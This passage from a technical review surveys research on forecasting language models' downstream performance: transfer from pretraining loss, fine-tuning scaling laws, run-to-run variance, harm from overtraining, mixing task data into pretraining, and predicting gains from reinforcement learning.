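| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Same transformer, trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table predicts the text perfectly but is the worst starting point for both tasks. The loss depends only on a model's predictions, and models with very different representations can make the same predictions. Learning a new task uses those representations.

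Liu and colleagues proposed using flatness, in addition to loss, to predict how well a model will transfer. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its weights hardly raise its loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. By their measure, the transformer trained to transfer badly was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling also made models flatter and improved their transfer. However, models trained on real text do not get this close to the lowest possible loss, so the experiment proves that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

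Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a similar gap in chemical language models. These models learn from molecules written as strings of symbols, and researchers then fine-tune them to predict properties such as activity against HIV. Sagawa and Kojima trained models with up to 204 million parameters on up to 42.4 billion tokens and tested them on 36 tasks. The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, data or compute.

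Larger models usually did better on the tasks too, but longer training helped much less. Fine-tuned performance levelled off before the model finished its first pass through the data. When the researchers froze the model and trained only a new output layer, performance on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse as the pretraining loss improved. Flatness did not predict the results either, which weakens the case for it as a general remedy.

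#### Does the pretraining text match the task?

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, looked for conditions under which more pretraining reliably helps. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on web text in one or two languages, fine-tuned checkpoints on translation, and measured quality with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. When the pretraining text contained equal amounts of both languages, BLEU rose smoothly:

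BLEU = (log(A × D_p^α))^β

D_p is the amount of pretraining data, and A, α and β are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the formula to the first four checkpoints and predicted the later ones well.

The formula failed for English-to-French translation when the model had been pretrained only on English and the fine-tuning set was fairly small. Beyond a certain point, more pretraining sometimes lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, even though the loss on the translations kept falling. A developer who tracked only the loss would therefore have continued pretraining on English text after it had started to make the translations worse.

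A poor match between languages is a warning sign, but it does not always cause this. For English-to-German translation, the formula held even when the model had seen only French or only Romanian in pretraining. Isik and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a few early checkpoints and trying to fit the formula. If it doesn't fit, the pretraining data probably suits the task badly.

Pretraining made little or no difference with the full translation datasets, which had 21 billion tokens for French. This agrees with Raffel and colleagues' result for French translation and with Hernandez and colleagues' formula, in which the value of pretraining shrinks relative to the dataset as the dataset grows.

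### Formulas for fine-tuning itself

A developer can avoid relying on the pretraining loss by fine-tuning several small models and extrapolating from their scores. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, tried this with models built like BERT. They pretrained eight models, the smallest with about 10,000 parameters, fine-tuned each five times per task, and fitted a power law relating error to model size. They used it to predict the scores of an 85-million-parameter model, about ten times the size of the largest of the eight.

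| Task | Training examples | Fit of the power law (R²) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (finding answers) | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.905 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,349 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| RACE (reading exams) | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.561 | 0.618 |
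| CoLA (judging grammar) | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.305 | 0.369 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 130,319 | 0.797 | 0.685 | 0.776 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.841 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.715 |

The pretraining loss of the same models followed a power law with an R² above 0.99, so fine-tuning made the results less regular. The fit was poor on all three tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples. The prediction for BoolQ was nearly right, but it had little room for error because always giving the more common answer already scores 0.62.

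Ivgi and colleagues also found that the small models needed their own settings. When they reused the large model's settings, the R² on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 0.998 to 0.83 and the line became too steep. Lourie and colleagues later found the same problem in pretraining. Tuning the settings for the small models uses part of the compute that those models save.

#### Two phases

Many developers have a model already and want to know how much more data to collect. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation and instruction-following. With large datasets, the loss followed the usual power law. With small ones it fell more slowly at first, then faster, which an ordinary power law cannot reproduce. They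 changed the formula to:

loss = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. B and β are constants, and D_l represents what the model had already learned about the task in pretraining. Both formulas have four constants, but the new one reduced the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007.

A made-up case shows why there are two phases. Let B = 100, D_l = 100, β = 0.5 and E = 1:

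| Examples | D^β | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 20 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Going from 100 examples to 400 removes only 8 per cent of the loss above E, because D_l is still much larger than D^β. Going from 1 million to 4 million removes nearly half. Someone who tried only a few hundred examples might therefore wrongly conclude that more data would hardly help.

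Early results can also make the wrong model look best, because a model that starts with a high D_l may improve more slowly later. Lin and colleagues tried choosing models by their size, by their performance before fine-tuning, and by their performance after fine-tuning on a small sample. None of these methods was reliable, and some of the rankings were nearly the reverse of the true order. Their own method fine-tunes each model on the largest sample that the available compute allows, then on repeatedly halved samples. It discards the results from the flat early phase and extends the line through the rest. This method picked a nearly optimal model with hundreds of times less compute than fine-tuning every candidate in full.

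#### Does pretraining add data or multiply it?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, combined fine-tuning data with model size in one formula. At Google, they used models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned for translation and summarisation, and got:

loss = A/(X^α × D_f^β) + E

D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and X is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data. On English-to-German translation, when X was model size, this formula had about 40 per cent less error on held-out cases than one with separate terms. The two did equally well when X was pretraining data. Increasing model size usually helped more than increasing pretraining data.

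Extrapolation was harder, and the formula badly mispredicted some results for the 16-billion-parameter model, especially on English-to-Chinese translation with methods that train only a small number of added parameters. Zhang and colleagues had only four smaller model sizes to fit. The large English–Chinese model had also been unstable in pretraining, and its pretraining loss did not fit the scaling curve either, so a problem in pretraining made the fine-tuning prediction inaccurate.

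These formulas differ in how they model pretraining's effect. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, doubling the pretraining data is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor, however much fine-tuning data there is. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a law with the same property, but adds a constant that limits how large the factor can become. For Hernandez and colleagues, the factor shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows, and for Lin and colleagues, pretraining adds a fixed amount that eventually stops mattering as the dataset grows. Each formula fits its own experiments, but they could give quite different forecasts to a developer planning to collect far more data than any trial run used.

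### Different results from the same data

Even with the same model, data and settings, fine-tuning twice can give different results. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT model 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. They varied only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the new output layer, which contains 0.0006 per cent of the model's parameters. On the three smaller tasks, they tried every combination of 25 orders and 25 sets of starting weights.

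| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Best run | Earlier published results for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 and 88.0 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 and 60.6 |
| SST (film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

The order of the data and the starting weights mattered about equally. Much of the variation on the small tasks came from failed runs, which scored about the same as always giving the most common answer. On MRPC, the best BERT run beat the published score of XLNet, a newer and generally stronger model. A researcher who runs one model many times and its competitor once can easily get the comparison wrong.

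The best scores also exaggerate the gains, because Dodge and colleagues chose the best runs using the same questions on which they reported results, and RTE has only 277 of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates luck on particular questions from real differences between runs, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each BERT size on MRPC. The smaller BERT's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but on an unlimited test set it would have been only about 0.21 points. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Picking a good run was therefore almost useless for the smaller model, but the larger model's runs differed in quality.

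Models with similar test scores can also generalize very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, and every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the runs.

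MNLI evidently contains too few examples of this kind to distinguish a model that uses word order from one that mostly checks whether the same words appear in both sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the two kinds of model occupy separate low-loss regions. This suggests that the weak models had learned a different solution to the task, not a slightly worse version of the same one. Even with an accurate forecast of the MNLI score, a developer could not have predicted which kind of model to expect.

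All these experiments used BERT, whose larger version has only 340 million parameters, so it is unclear whether such large differences persist in recent, much larger models. Increasing size alone probably doesn't remove them, since the larger version of BERT was less stable than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the larger Qwen2.5 models do not settle the question, because they reset some of the pretrained weights, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Until someone repeats the BERT experiments on models of modern size, a developer with a small dataset should run fine-tuning several times and test each resulting model on unfamiliar kinds of question.

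### When longer pretraining does harm

Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra training can hurt a model's performance after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

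The base model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on human preference data, the 3-trillion-token version did about 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2 per cent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed at the level of a model with half as much pretraining.

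Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The noise raised the loss more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the loss with noise still fell as pretraining continued, because the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Later, sensitivity grew faster and the loss with noise rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and with larger learning rates the loss began to rise after less pretraining.

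They also proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning feature n changes the expected loss after adding noise by at least:

(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

Here σ_n is the strength of the feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. When σ_n falls below 2dγ², this quantity is positive, and learning the feature makes the noisy network worse. The late features are so weak that learning them helps the network less than the added effect of noise harms it.

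A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can also stop the model from learning the new task well. In the small models, choosing the best learning rate for the task prevented harm only in some cases. For example, performance on the task itself eventually got worse on two of the datasets, RTE and TREC (a set of questions to classify).

There is less evidence from full-sized models. The public OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. The controlled experiments avoided this problem but used only tiny models. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no harm up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the billion-parameter model, so they may not have reached the turning point. If the turning point depends on this ratio,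 some current small models are well past it, including K2-Horizon, which was trained on nearly 6,000 tokens per parameter.

### Moving the task data into pretraining

Another way to reduce the damage is to mix the fine-tuning data into pretraining, which leaves less for fine-tuning to change. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) did this and then fine-tuned on the same data as usual. Working at the data-curation company DatologyAI, they pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, taking up to 5 per cent of them from a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens. At 5 per cent, pretraining repeated that dataset about 33 times.

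The table compares these models with ones trained on the specialised data only during fine-tuning. The last column shows how far the new method closed the gap between an ordinary billion-parameter model and one three times as large.

| Specialised data | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
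| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose by as much as 6 points, even though the reductions in loss look small. The models also retained more general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed smaller changes.

Repeating specialised text did surprisingly little harm in pretraining, apparently because the general text around each specialised passage kept the model from memorising it. During fine-tuning, the loss on unseen specialised text began to rise after about five passes through the data. Mixing general text into fine-tuning helped ordinary models, but they still did worse than models that had seen the specialised text in pretraining.

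Early mixing can still help less, or even hurt, if the dataset is small. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, even a small share of a long pretraining run repeated the data so many times that the benefit shrank or became negative. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better for the 30-million-token set, but the 3-million-token set was too small even for that.

The best share therefore depends on the length of the run, and Baek and colleagues found a way to forecast it. They split the loss on unseen specialised text into two power laws:

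test loss = (A × T^b + C) + G × T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the loss on the specialised text the model trains on, which falls because b is negative. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text, which grows because g is positive. Early in training, the loss in brackets falls faster than the gap grows, and overfitting begins when the gap starts to grow faster than that loss falls. The constants b, C, G and g change with the share of specialised data. The further reduction in loss from fine-tuning also followed a power law in T, and subtracting it from the loss on unseen text gives the final loss.

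Using runs with at most 5 per cent music, they correctly predicted that a model with 10 per cent music would start to get worse at around 70 billion tokens. From results up to 120 billion tokens, they also predicted that a 2 per cent share would overtake 5 per cent at about 280 billion. In the full runs, measured before fine-tuning, 2 per cent was best beyond about 240 billion. These forecasts are useful because an ordinary scaling law would not predict such a turning point, but they extrapolate only modestly and cover one model size.

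The method requires a new pretraining run, so it is worthwhile only for a model that will be heavily used. Baek and colleagues estimate that their specialised billion-parameter model would have to process about a trillion tokens for its users before it became cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. An organisation that expects less use, or has only a few million tokens of its own data, would probably do better to fine-tune.

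## Can the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining be predicted?

Developers can often predict the final result of a reinforcement learning run once it is half finished. Predicting the gain before the run starts is harder, because training recipes differ in where their scores level off. The base model's pretraining loss helps predict the gain, but the evidence for this comes from small, carefully controlled experiments.

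### Large gains from little compute

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the last step in training Olmo 3, compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to an equation and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The average reward is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The update raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens in each attempt in proportion to these differences.

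Reinforcement learning after pretraining doesn't change the model's pretraining compute, so a forecast based only on that compute misses the whole gain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14 to 33 per cent. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the mixture, the score rose to 46 per cent.

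This stage can also use little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates about 20 per cent for the related DeepSeek-R1, so the amount is uncertain even for unusually well-documented models. The amount is also growing quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

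*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

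They applied this measure to published results for many kinds of post-training enhancement, including some that only change the prompt:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to write out its reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | The same |
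| Choosing among 100 solutions with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | 10% | The same |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | The same |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. As the last row shows, one technique could help as much as thousands of times the compute on one test and not at all on another. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to predict such gains, concluded that there was too little data and that researchers needed experiments on how well different techniques combine.

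In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Other models and tests gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking when answering contributed about equally, so each would account for roughly a factor of three in a tenfold gain.

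This estimate relies on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and no reliable way to predict how much scores on a given benchmark would improve. A developer also can't tell from a gain measured afterwards what further training would add.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores change during reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times. The share of right answers, R, followed this curve:

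R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a hypothetical model starts at a score of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1. It would score 0.41 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 8,000 and 0.59 after 32,000. The second fourfold increase in compute would raise the score about half as much as the first. With an exponent of 2, the model would reach 0.59 after 8,000 GPU-hours.

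In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because scores behave differently early on. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores closely followed the predicted curve. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually answers everything correctly. The S-shaped curve also predicted the scores of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

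These extrapolations are short compared with those for pretraining loss. The fitted curve implies that the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. Assuming that the score would stop rising at 50,000 GPU-hours would have given an error of about 0.03 at most. The forecast was useful mainly because it showed that the score was about to level off.

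#### Ceilings differ by recipe

Small technical choices can change the ceiling. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program and update its weights with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by computing the model's last layer at higher precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The rule for turning rewards into updates also affected the ceiling, while several other choices mostly changed how fast the score rose.

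ScaleRL is a recipe that combines the best choices. Returning to lower precision within that recipe hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect of one choice depends on the others. The table gives the fitted values for ScaleRL and three variations. Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

| Version | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
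| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

A short trial can favour the wrong recipe. According to these curves, the standard version has made about 70 per cent of its possible gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the version with larger batches has made only about 15 per cent. But the version with larger batches eventually reaches a higher score.

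The formula also works only if training stays stable. The recipe Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. In both cases, a growing share of the model's attempts had been cut off at the length limit. Training usually became unstable when that share reached 10 to 15 per cent.

Finally, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and a forecast that is accurate for them can be wrong for other kinds of problems. AIME scores generally rose along with test scores, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while test scores kept rising.

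### Other tests and less orderly runs

Cheng and colleagues tested such forecasts on standard benchmarks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They tried Khatri and colleagues' formula and a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and ACPBench, a planning test.

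Neither formula was always better. Scores in the run with only mathematics problems kept rising roughly as the simpler formula predicted, while several scores in the run that included coding began to level off. The two formulas' curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, so a forecaster could not have told then which would be more accurate.

Those steps also revealed little about the ceilings. For LiveCodeBench, the curve fitted to the mathematics run had a ceiling of 100 per cent and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, while the curve fitted to the mixed run had a ceiling of 48.5 per cent. The actual scores at step 200 were 35 and 37 per cent respectively.

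On tasks unlike the training problems, even the direction of change is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 31 to 23 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 43 to 53.

Forecasts are worse when less of the run is available. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and tested how well 11 language models and 8 other methods could predict the rest of each run from its first fifth. They compared each forecast's error with the error from assuming no further change. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model cut the error by 66 per cent and the best curve-fitting method by 62 per cent. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the reductions were 43 and 13 per cent. About a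 third of the best language model's advantage on reward curves came from reading the experiment's description and code. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

Measuring something other than the reward may help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) chooses a measure that changes predictably in early checkpoints and extends its curve. It predicted that measure to nearly twice the post-training compute, with an average error of 3.8 per cent of the measure's range. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts the scores a later model would give to each possible next token, by extending the change between two checkpoints in a straight line. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7 per cent on four mathematics and coding tests, compared with 44.8 per cent for a model that had actually received the extra training.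 The method is therefore a useful way to improve a model, but it slightly overestimated the result of the real run.

### Predicting the gain from the base model

Before a reinforcement learning run starts, there is no reward curve to extend, so a forecast has to rely on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be predicted from the base model by training models to play chess. Small models can play chess reasonably well, so it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the researchers could check every move.

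They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. Then they fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, the results fitted this formula:

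score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relationship strengthened as reinforcement learning continued. The magnitude of the rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more games started reinforcement learning at a higher level and improved faster.

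This is more encouraging than the findings on supervised fine-tuning, where models with similar losses can score quite differently. But Shen and colleagues' models shared a design and a source of training data, and differences in these are two of the main reasons why loss can be a poor predictor of scores.

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the budget. When compute was scarce, nearly all of it was best spent on pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues then combined their formula with a Chinchilla-style loss formula to choose the model size as well. They predicted a best share of about 20 per cent at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice,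 and 28 per cent at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did.

Like other straight-line forecasts of scores, the formula cannot hold indefinitely. Shen and colleagues found that the strongest models were already improving more slowly on easy puzzles, and they present the formula as a local trend.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, they pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints from this run and applied reinforcement learning to each. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores, and the checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size and one pretraining run, it can't show whether the loss also predicts differences between models of different sizes or from different laboratories.

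### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The value of testing the base model first depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to it. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. According to Shen and colleagues' account of the dispute, their evidence was that base models matched or beat the trained versions when given many attempts at each problem (pass@k with large k). Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued instead that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones.

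Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@1,000. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, while average pass@1,000 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a developer could sample the base model many times and treat the problems it solves as the limit of what training can achieve. Putting more compute into pretraining would then make sense. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, testing the base model this way could badly underestimate the finished model.

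Cheng and colleagues found examples of both patterns. The table compares the Qwen base model with the versions trained by reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Training problems | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics and coding | 12.0 | 31.2 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
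| CodeContests (programming) | Mathematics | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Mathematics and coding | 19.7 | 31.6 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | Mathematics | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | Mathematics and coding | 3.8 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 67.0 |

The AIME results are weaker evidence than they look. Each year's test has 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent is a difference of two problems. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would also find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. A fall in pass@1024 may therefore mean only that the trained model's guesses are less varied.

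Even where the base model's pass@1024 sets a limit, that limit is too loose to predict the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt. The base model solved 90 per cent of AIME 2024 problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, but both trained versions solved fewer than half with one attempt per problem.

Studies of individual problems also support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts, as the sharpening view predicts.

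Shen and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning in chess depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it lifted some correct moves that had a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

Cheng and colleagues grouped Qwen's solutions by the method they used. After training on mathematics, 12.7 per cent of the solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later attempts used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list it must check. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used that method. Cheng and colleagues also proved,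 for a simplified model, that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has gained a new ability.

The answer may also depend on the length and method of training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a run that seemed to have levelled off improved from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve, because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and that a well-planned sequence of problems can overcome this. A limit estimated from the base model, or from an early plateau, may therefore apply only to one training setup.

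### The best scores at a given pretraining compute

Developers can also look at how well others have done with a similar amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models, most of them openly released, to estimate the highest score that post-training can realistically reach at each level of pretraining compute. It defined this as the score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. This score followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs it was 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH.

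Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where post-training evidently adds much more. The best post-trained scores, which form the boundary, rose fairly consistently with compute, whereas base models with more compute sometimes did worse than those with less.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it on models from the next three months. If it still held, 98 per cent of the new models should have scored below it. On four of the six tests, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. The average error over all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed limit that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. They checked only new models within the earlier models' range of compute, so the results don't show how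 well the boundary would hold for larger models.

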